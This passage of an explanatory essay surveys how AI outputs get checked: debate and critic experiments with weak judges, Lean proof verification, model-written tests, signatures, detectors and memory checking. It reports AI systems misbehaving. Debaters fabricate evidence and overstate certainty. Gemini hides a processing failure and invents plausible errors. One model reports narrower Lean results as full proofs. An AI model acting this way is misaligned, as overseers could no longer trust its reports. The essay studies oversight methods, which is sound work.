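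Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weak judge. A stronger model wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 14 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that gave the answer, though for one of these pairs the gain was 7 points under simpler instructions. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs.

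Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the objection instead of just reporting it. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B was one of the judges that gained nothing. It did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

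The successful judges could test what the critic said. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. An objection to a source is harder to test this way, because the evidence usually lies outside the debate. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

Presentation matters more when judges can't test what they hear. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that devices such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts among 369 people by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, even though the evidence was the same.

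### Debaters who bend the evidence or fetch their own

Competitive debate can make the evidence worse. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues had pairs of models argue over whether another model's answer contained a mistake. For four of six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger debater working alone. The debaters often misrepresented what the task required, which Chen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence, and they overstated their certainty.

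Chen and colleagues explain this with a standard result about cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Each debater wants only to win, so there is an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer and a sensible judge would ignore them. Debates need not end up there, but competition alone doesn't guarantee that they will be informative. Their alternative asks the debaters to help each other find missing evidence and uses a program to check that each quotation matches the text exactly. The program catches invented quotations but would pass an accurate quotation from a false document.

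In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the debaters find their own documents. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each writes a new query after reading the other's reply. The system was up to 5.5% more accurate than an earlier one that chose all its documents before the debate began. Tool-MAD scores each reply on whether it addresses the claim and on its "faithfulness", the share of its statements that the retrieved text supports. If the debaters agree and both score well, the debate ends without a judge.

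Faithfulness depends on a document's content, regardless of where that content came from. If one debater had retrieved Wikipedia's article on the Casio watch and the other had retrieved the BBC article that repeated Wikipedia's error, they would have agreed on the wrong year with high scores, and no judge would have seen the case.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) guards against losing a lone dissenting page by giving each retrieved document to a separate agent. Each agent answers from its document alone, and another model weighs the answers over several rounds. One agent would argue for Williamson's denial, though the agents with reference lists might still outnumber it.

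### One disputed source, three debates

None of these experiments isolates what happens when a debate depends on whether a source is sound. Suppose the rain gauge in Leeds failed on Tuesday, and the weather service's model, which turns gauge readings into reports, filled the gap with a plausible 14 millimetres, although the day was dry. A judge has to decide whether it rained, and one debater cites the report.

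In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) leave lies out of their mathematical model of debate. They reason that lying doesn't help a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test it and penalise the liar. Both conditions might hold for the false report, or either might fail.

**The opponent can show that the report is bad.** The opponent has found the gauge's log, which is blank for Tuesday, and the judge opens it and sees that the report isn't based on a reading. The judge loses a reason to think it rained and is back where they were before anyone cited the report. To conclude that Tuesday was dry, the judge needs other evidence, such as a working gauge nearby that recorded no rain.

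Debate reduces the time needed for checking here. In the earlier illustration, a checker who followed every reference examined 40 sources in 400 minutes. If an opponent names the bad source, the judge has to check only that one, which takes 10 minutes. The judge doesn't have to trust the opponent, because the judge can use the log to determine whether the opponent is right.

If both debaters believe the report, the opponent accepts what it says about the rain and either argues about something else or loses. The judge has no reason to single out a statement that both sides accept. This outcome is more likely when the debaters are copies of one model, as they were for Rahman, Carro and Elasky and their colleagues. Using models from different companies would only partly help, since they also share many mistakes. If the weather service filled the gap with the same model the debaters use, they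 will probably find its figure plausible.

**The judge can't check the opponent's objection.** The opponent says that the report isn't based on any reading, and the other debater says that it is. The weather service doesn't publish its logs, so the judge has nothing to compare either claim with.

What the judge should conclude from an objection, or from silence, depends on how selective the opponent is. Let $p$ be the share of sources that are bad, $a$ the probability that the opponent objects to a bad source, and $b$ the probability that the opponent objects to a good one. If the judge can't check anything, then

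$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b},$$

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-b)}.$$

With an invented 20% of sources bad, three kinds of opponent give these results:

| Opponent | Objects to bad sources | Objects to good sources | Chance the source is bad after an objection | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
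| Shares the source's errors | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Attacks everything | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

An opponent's silence is good evidence that a source is sound if the opponent can tell good sources from bad ones. If the opponent shares the source's errors, its silence leaves the judge's estimate at 20%, although the two transcripts may look identical. An opponent who attacks every source is equally uninformative, and the rules of debate encourage this because there is no penalty for an objection that nobody can check. If the judge could obtain the logs in some cases and penalise debaters for false objections, attacking every source would no longer be a good strategy.

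Without the log, the sensible verdict is "undecided". Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could know, but most of the experiments above made judges choose one side. Model judges may also be reluctant to leave a question open even when they are allowed to. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases in which model judges backed one side although the evidence pointed both ways. When the judges had to list the evidence before ruling, most of these verdicts went against evidence the judge had just listed.

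### Debaters who have read a false passage

The experiment closest to these three debates is in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote false passages to go with questions about facts, common sense and morals. The researchers used only the passages that proved most misleading in two further checks. Three agents then discussed each question after none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. Nobody told them it might be wrong. The researchers ran the discussions with Llama and with two other open models.

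The agents chose an answer by voting or by taking the last speaker's answer. They had no assigned sides and no separate judge. Becker and colleagues compared each discussion with a majority vote among three copies that had read the same material but never spoke to one another.

When one agent in three had read the false passage, discussion was no better than the plain vote. On moral questions, discussion was 7 to 12 points worse when the agents voted at the end, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the other two, who would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three had read the passage, discussion often did better than the plain vote, by as much as 24 points, or 29 if the last speaker's answer counted.

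So agents that have all read the same false source can still recover, at least on questions like these. Their training data probably included information that conflicted with the passage. Training would help less with a question about a rain gauge in Leeds, where the report may be the only text on the subject.

Llama, which had written the passages, recovered on fewer tasks than the other two models. The whole difference may be due to the other two reasoning before they answer, so this result doesn't show that a model has more trouble doubting its own writing.

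Adding one sentence to warn the agents that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting. The warning did not significantly lower scores when the passage was true.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested a judge who hears from debaters or a critic when the same model also wrote the disputed source. Becker and colleagues used sources that the model had written itself, but they had no judge. The studies with judges supplied either good sources or none.

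The test would need about 1,050 questions whose answers are in records that the debaters can't see. Researchers would prepare one source for each question, half of them true and half false. The debaters' model would write a third of the sources, another company's model a third, and people the rest, all following the same instructions about what each source should claim. Two debaters would take opposite sides, and the one whose side the source contradicts could challenge it.

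Half of the judges would be able to open the record behind a source whenever a debater asked them to. The others would see only the debate. Every judge could answer "undecided" and would have to name the evidence that decided the matter.

The experiment would measure $a$ and $b$ directly. If debaters object to fewer false sources when their own model wrote them, but object to just as many good ones, then self-written sources are harder to expose. With about 175 false sources in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the objection rate from 60% to 45%. The difference between the two groups of judges would show how much of the benefit of debate comes from the argument and how much from being able to open the log.

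### Finding a flaw and showing it

Critique, which needs only one model to point out flaws, had an early success in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries along with a model's criticisms of them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that these readers identified about 50% more flaws than they found without help. Summaries are convenient to criticise because the reader can check a criticism, such as that a name is wrong, against the original.

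A model can also detect that something is wrong without being able to show it. Recchia and colleagues imagine asking a debater for the most likely next word in a document. The debater may predict the word correctly from thousands of small patterns that it can't put into words, so training it to win debates may teach it to give whichever answer is easier to defend. A critic could have the same problem with a fabricated citation. The title may resemble many invented titles the critic has seen, but if the critic can say only that the title looks made up, an editor has nothing to check.

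Elasky and colleagues cite another finding by Saunders and colleagues, that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. Whether critics keep up with the text they check therefore depends on whether models improve faster at criticising or at writing answers that are hard to criticise.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose a medical answer gets the diagnosis wrong but the dose right. If a critic attacks the dose and the judge rejects the answer, an ordinary test counts that as a success. To catch such cases, Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts either confirmed that each long solution was correct or marked where it went wrong, so researchers can compare a critic's objection with the real flaw. Similarly, a paper might contain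 one garbled reference to a real source and one fabricated reference. If a critic persuades an editor to reject the paper over the garbled reference, the fabricated one goes undetected and other writers may copy it.

### Critics that invent flaws

Critics also report flaws that aren't there. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test in which the researchers planted errors in 150 published papers on medicine and supply chains. Each paper got a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (often "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

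| Papers given to Gemini | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 3 and 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, Gemini failed to process the papers but did not report the failure. It returned tidy tables of errors that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and reasons. It had apparently inferred the kind of error the researchers were looking for and generated more of the same.

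Gemini had to fetch every paper from a web address, and its results may have collapsed because it failed to open many of them, not because of batch size. It found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven, and the batches of eight were hardly larger, so I would not attribute the collapse to a simple limit on how much it can read. That explanation would be speculative in any case, since the test used one model and one run at each size.

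In the smaller batches, Gemini found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims. Reversed claims are the most worrying of these errors in a real source, because the sentence still reads naturally.

Larger 2025 tests cited by Parekh and colleagues also found that models miss many errors. One test used 83 published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the known errors, and known errors made up at most 6.1% of what any model reported. Some of the other reported errors may also have been real. In another test, which planted errors in papers, reviewers judged that most of the other problems the models flagged were genuine mistakes in the original papers. The judge therefore has to check unexpected objections before dismissing them, which adds work.

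Some of that checking takes almost no effort. A program can search a paper for "telepathic squirrel" and reject the finding if the words aren't there. The same search can confirm any objection about what a source contains, but not one about where the source came from. If a critic claims that the report on Leeds isn't based on a gauge reading, somebody has to obtain the log, because the text of the report can't show whether the critic is right.

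## Whether checks can rest on something models did not write

The gauge log could settle the argument about Leeds because an instrument produced it, and a model's guess about the weather can't change what the instrument recorded. Few claims have a log like that, but some have a proof that a program can check, a test that software passes or fails, an experiment that somebody can repeat, or a record of where a document came from. Each of these can protect part of a claim from a model's mistakes. The rest still needs checking, and models increasingly write the material used to check it.

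### What Lean checks

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. It turns each proof into one long expression that spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. The rules lead only from true statements to other true statements, so if the kernel works and the axioms (the few starting assumptions) are true, an accepted theorem is true as written in Lean, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, but as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, Lean records the gap as a term, and a command that lists a theorem's assumptions will reveal it.

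Writing such proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). Models now do most of that work. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify a paper. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. According to company figures repeated in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to write it in Lean.

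Rerunning a kernel usually takes much less time than that. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one new kernel checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is about whole numbers, and Openwall (2026) records that both Lean's kernel and a separately written one accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, explains that the second kernel did not have the first one's bug, but that a single proof could exploit unrelated bugs in both. The two checkers' errors were therefore independent in the ordinary sense, but both checkers failed because somebody had chosen an input that exploited both bugs. Independent checkers protect less well against an opponent who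 can study all of them in advance than against accidental errors.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked this proof. A model has therefore written part of the checking software, though in about the safest way possible, because a false theorem would have to get past both kernels. De Moura notes that the proof doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program.

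### Whether the statement is the intended one

A kernel can't tell whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. These two lines of Lean define prime numbers and prove that every whole number has a prime factor:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
theorem has_prime_factor (n : Nat) : ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n := ⟨1, fun _ h => .inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h), Nat.one_dvd n⟩
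```

Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small demonstration files. One proves that every number has a prime factor, using a definition of "prime" that omits the usual condition that a prime must be greater than 1. The number 1 therefore counts as prime, and since 1 divides everything, the theorem is trivial. In ordinary mathematics the theorem is false, because 1 has no prime factor. The proof is valid under the file's definition, so running more kernels won't reveal the problem. Three files with altered definitions or types passed every automated check, including a second kernel, and only a person who read the definitions would have caught them.

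The mathematician Kevin Buzzard turned this concern into a procedure in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Before believing that somebody has checked a theorem in Lean, he recommends asking four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard's main example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the code beside the paper could easily assume that the code proved more than that. For many of the other papers, nobody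 had yet answered all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect the tests to fail.

Compiling the code can take a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem can be harder still. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He writes that the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

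This is better evidence than it sounds, because many mistakes in a definition make the theorem false, and a false theorem has no valid proof. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros, which $0^3+0^3=0^3$ refutes. But the mistake about primes makes the theorem easier to prove. A model that keeps revising its definitions until Lean accepts something will discard mistakes that make the theorem false and keep those that make it easier to prove.

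The obvious remedy is for whoever wants the result to write the statement first. Comparator, a tool for Lean, takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof. According to its documentation, the trusted side also lists the axioms the proof may use. This works well when Mathlib already has the necessary definitions. If the solver has to supply some of them, the documentation says that an additional verifier, possibly a human, must check them every time.

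Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Instances of a model write this website, which presents 26 of its results as machine-checked. In November 2026 they asked Buzzard's questions about their own files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove, and the audit listed another 20 discrepancies to fix later. Models also compared the pages with the files, so they may have missed others.

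### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, its proof there may not confirm the argument in the accompanying paper. In a small opening example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a ChatGPT model a bad proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof relied on an incorrect factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean's acceptance therefore confirmed the theorem but not the argument the researchers had submitted.

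They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function's first $m$ derivatives by using $m+4$ derivatives of the function it came from:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs $m+5$ derivatives. Elsewhere, Lean proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

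No direct reply seems to have appeared. The closest is *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians and Lean developers. They see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also report that many pairs of papers and Lean proofs in OpenAI's later release "diverge in subtle or significant ways". The two groups agree about the facts. A reader who needs only the theorem can ignore the mismatch, but one who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives in other work has only a model-written paper to rely on.

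Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem if one method must work for every possible text. But people can often settle what a particular lemma means, just as they can show that many particular programs halt, and the researchers did so here. When they asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies, it took about three minutes in each of the two cases, but the manual checking was slow.

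*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes software that builds this comparison into the process. AI agents translate a statistics paper into Lean result by result, following the paper's own proofs, and compare each formal statement with the original before trying to prove it. Wang ran the system on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that had since been publicly corrected, and it found the known error in each. When the same model worked with Lean directly, it reported some results as proved even though its formal statements were narrower than the paper's. The comparison still depends on a model's reading of the paper, but each verdict comes with evidence that someone can rerun without a model.

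### Tests that share the program's mistake

Most software has no formal proof, so developers test it. A test supplies an input and an expected output, and a computer compares the expected output with what the program returns. The comparison takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone or something has to provide the expected output.

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, but a model misreads this as £50 or more and writes a program that gives free delivery on an order of exactly £50. If the same model writes the tests, it may list free delivery as the right result for that order, and the program will pass. Answer keys written by a model have the same weakness. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question will score 100% against its own key.

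*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) studies the tests that models write after seeing faulty code. The models tend to treat the fault as intended behaviour and write tests that confirm it. However, most tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the repaired version, so they failed to detect the fault but did not require it to be present.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) measured how many faults model-written tests caught in many versions of the same programs, written by five models. Even after the researchers supplied inputs that trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour, the corrected tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the tests already had the right inputs, the problem must largely have been the expected outputs. The researchers could count the missed faults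 because they had a reference program to compare with, which a developer writing something new doesn't have.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) helps explain the low figure. The inputs most likely to expose an error tend to be unusual cases, and models have the most trouble predicting the right output for these. For example, the right output for a £20 order is easy to predict, but that order doesn't test the £50 rule.

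A smaller study, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), points the other way. Model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison may be unfair to the humans, because the models had retrieved context, the human tests were general-purpose, and real bugs tend to be those that a project's own tests missed. Still, the study shows that a model's tests can be useful when the model has more information than the code alone.

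Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of programs are faulty and good programs always pass. If a program passes tests that catch 30% of faulty programs, the chance that it is faulty falls only to about 15%. With tests that catch 69%, it falls to about 7%. To do much better, a developer needs expected outputs from another source, such as the shop's manager, who knows what the offer means.

### Measurements

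Experiment is the natural way to check claims that no proof can settle, because the result of a measurement comes from the world. It is also often the slowest way, since a clinical trial takes years, although some measurements, such as reading a gauge, take only a moment.

Mistakes can enter in the design of an experiment, before any measurement. A thermometer in direct sunlight accurately measures its own temperature, but that is a bad estimate of the air temperature. Proving the wrong theorem is a similar mistake. If a model designs the experiment, somebody has to check that it measures what the claim is about. Repeating the experiment with the same kind of equipment may not reveal the problem, because two gauges of the same make can share a fault, just as two models can.

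Mistakes can also enter after a measurement is taken, when it is recorded or reported. The weather service's model filled a gap in the record, and most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers were real results from the wrong experiment. Repeating the measurement would expose such errors, but a checker can't measure a past event, such as Tuesday's rain, again and has to rely on a record. The checker then has to ask where the record came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

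### Identifiers, dated archives and signatures

An identifier such as a DOI takes seconds to look up and shows that somebody registered something. The registry's log can be more informative than the document, because whoever uploads a paper chooses the date printed on it but not the date the registry records. DataCite's log, for example, revealed the false dates on the invented authors' Zenodo papers.

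A copy of a page that a web archive saved in 2015 can't contain text from ChatGPT, even if the live page has changed since. This makes old copies useful for testing AI detectors, because if a detector flags one, it is almost certainly wrong. Old copies are less useful as a source of facts, because they don't cover recent events and they contain human errors. An archive from 2015 would have the BBC's wrong date for the Casio watch, for example.

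Digital signatures can protect new documents. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed. This takes almost no effort per document once readers have a trustworthy copy of the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. The weather service could validly sign its report of 14 millimetres of rain in Leeds even if the day was dry. A person can also sign a text that a model wrote, but readers would still know whom to hold responsible.

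### Text detectors

If nobody recorded a text's origin, a checker can try to infer it from the writing. The best detectors now raise very few false alarms. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a much larger test, using old web archives in the way just described, and Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 pages.

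Detectors miss model-written text more often than they wrongly flag human text. In the same study, Pangram caught 70.8% of the model-written texts in languages other than English, and an open detector caught only 36.3%. If half of a set of such pages were model-written, 23% of the pages left after removing everything Pangram flagged would still be model-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that high scores on AI text largely disappeared after the text was edited to seem human.

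Detectors have more trouble with text of mixed authorship than with text written wholly by humans or wholly by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* used texts that were wholly one or the other, but many real documents are mixed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram classed as AI and GPTZero classed as human.

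*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false alarms on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. A checker who wants to catch partly AI-written pages must therefore accept many more false alarms.

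People define AI-written text differently. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) counts human text as AI prose after any pass through a model, even one that changes about 2% of the words, while Pangram does so only when the editing exceeds a threshold. The study also found that leading language models can now match specialised detectors, with almost no false alarms, so the check on whether a model wrote a source may itself depend on a model. False alarms were more common on newer human text, perhaps because people have begun to write more like models, or because some of the supposedly human text was AI-written.

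Even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote a text, not whether its facts are right.

### Memory checking

In 1991, Blum, Evans and colleagues introduced memory checking, a precise account of how a little trusted information can protect a lot of untrusted information. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, by Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, describes a user who keeps a large store on a remote, unreliable server and has only a small amount of trusted local storage. With high probability, every request returns either the right value or a failure notice.

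One standard method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. The server fingerprints every record, pairs up the fingerprints, fingerprints each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. The user keeps only that last one.

Suppose the store has about a million records ($2^{20}$) and the user asks for the rainfall in Leeds on Tuesday. The server sends the record with 20 other fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. The user combines them step by step and compares the result with the fingerprint kept at home. If anyone has altered the record, the two won't match. At 32 bytes each, the 20 fingerprints add 640 bytes, and doubling the store adds only one more fingerprint. To change a record, the user first checks the old one in the same way and then computes the new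 top fingerprint. Boyle and colleagues prove that, in general, the work per request must grow roughly with the logarithm of the store's size.

A library could use this to protect its catalogue from later contamination. If it had published the top fingerprint in October 2022, a checker today could confirm that an entry was there before ChatGPT existed, without trusting whoever now runs the server. If the catalogue was in alphabetical order, the server could also prove that a title was missing by producing the two neighbouring entries it would have fallen between. An article dated 2021 but missing from such a catalogue would be worth checking further.

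The guarantee covers only changes made after a record is stored. If the weather service's model wrote 14 millimetres into the store on Tuesday night, every later check will confirm that the record still reads 14 millimetres, whether or not that figure was right. The conference organizer's fixed records had the same limit. A citation-only entry would pass every check if it was already in the catalogue when the library took the fingerprint.

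Combining the methods can make up for some of their individual weaknesses. A rain gauge could sign each reading as it takes it, and the weather service could put the signed readings in a store whose top fingerprint it publishes daily. The model could not then fill Tuesday's gap without the gauge's key, and a reader could trace any report to a reading or find that there was none. Somebody would still have to visit the gauge occasionally to check whether a leaf had blocked it.

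| Anchor | What the checker trusts | What a pass establishes | Cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Kernel, axioms, definitions | The theorem is true as written in Lean | Often hours of model time to write; usually little to recheck | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Tests and answer keys | The expected outputs | The program gives those outputs for those inputs | Almost nothing to run; human work to set the outputs | Untried inputs and shared misreadings |
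| Measurement | The instrument and the person or program recording it | What the instrument registered | From a moment to years | Whether it measured the right thing |
| Registered identifier | The registry | Somebody registered the item on a certain date | Seconds | Whether its author and contents are genuine |
| Dated archive | The archive's dates | The text existed by that date | A lookup | Human errors, and anything more recent |
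| Digital signature | The signer's key | The key's holder signed exactly this text | Almost nothing per document | Whether the text is true, and who wrote it |
| Text detector | Its measured error rates | Whether a model probably wrote the text | A small fee per page | Edited text, and whether the facts are right |
| Memory checking | One stored fingerprint | Nobody has altered the record since the user last approved it | About 20 extra fingerprints per lookup in a million records | Whether the record was ever true |

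None of these anchors shows whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it, so an editor still has to read the article or trust someone or something that has.
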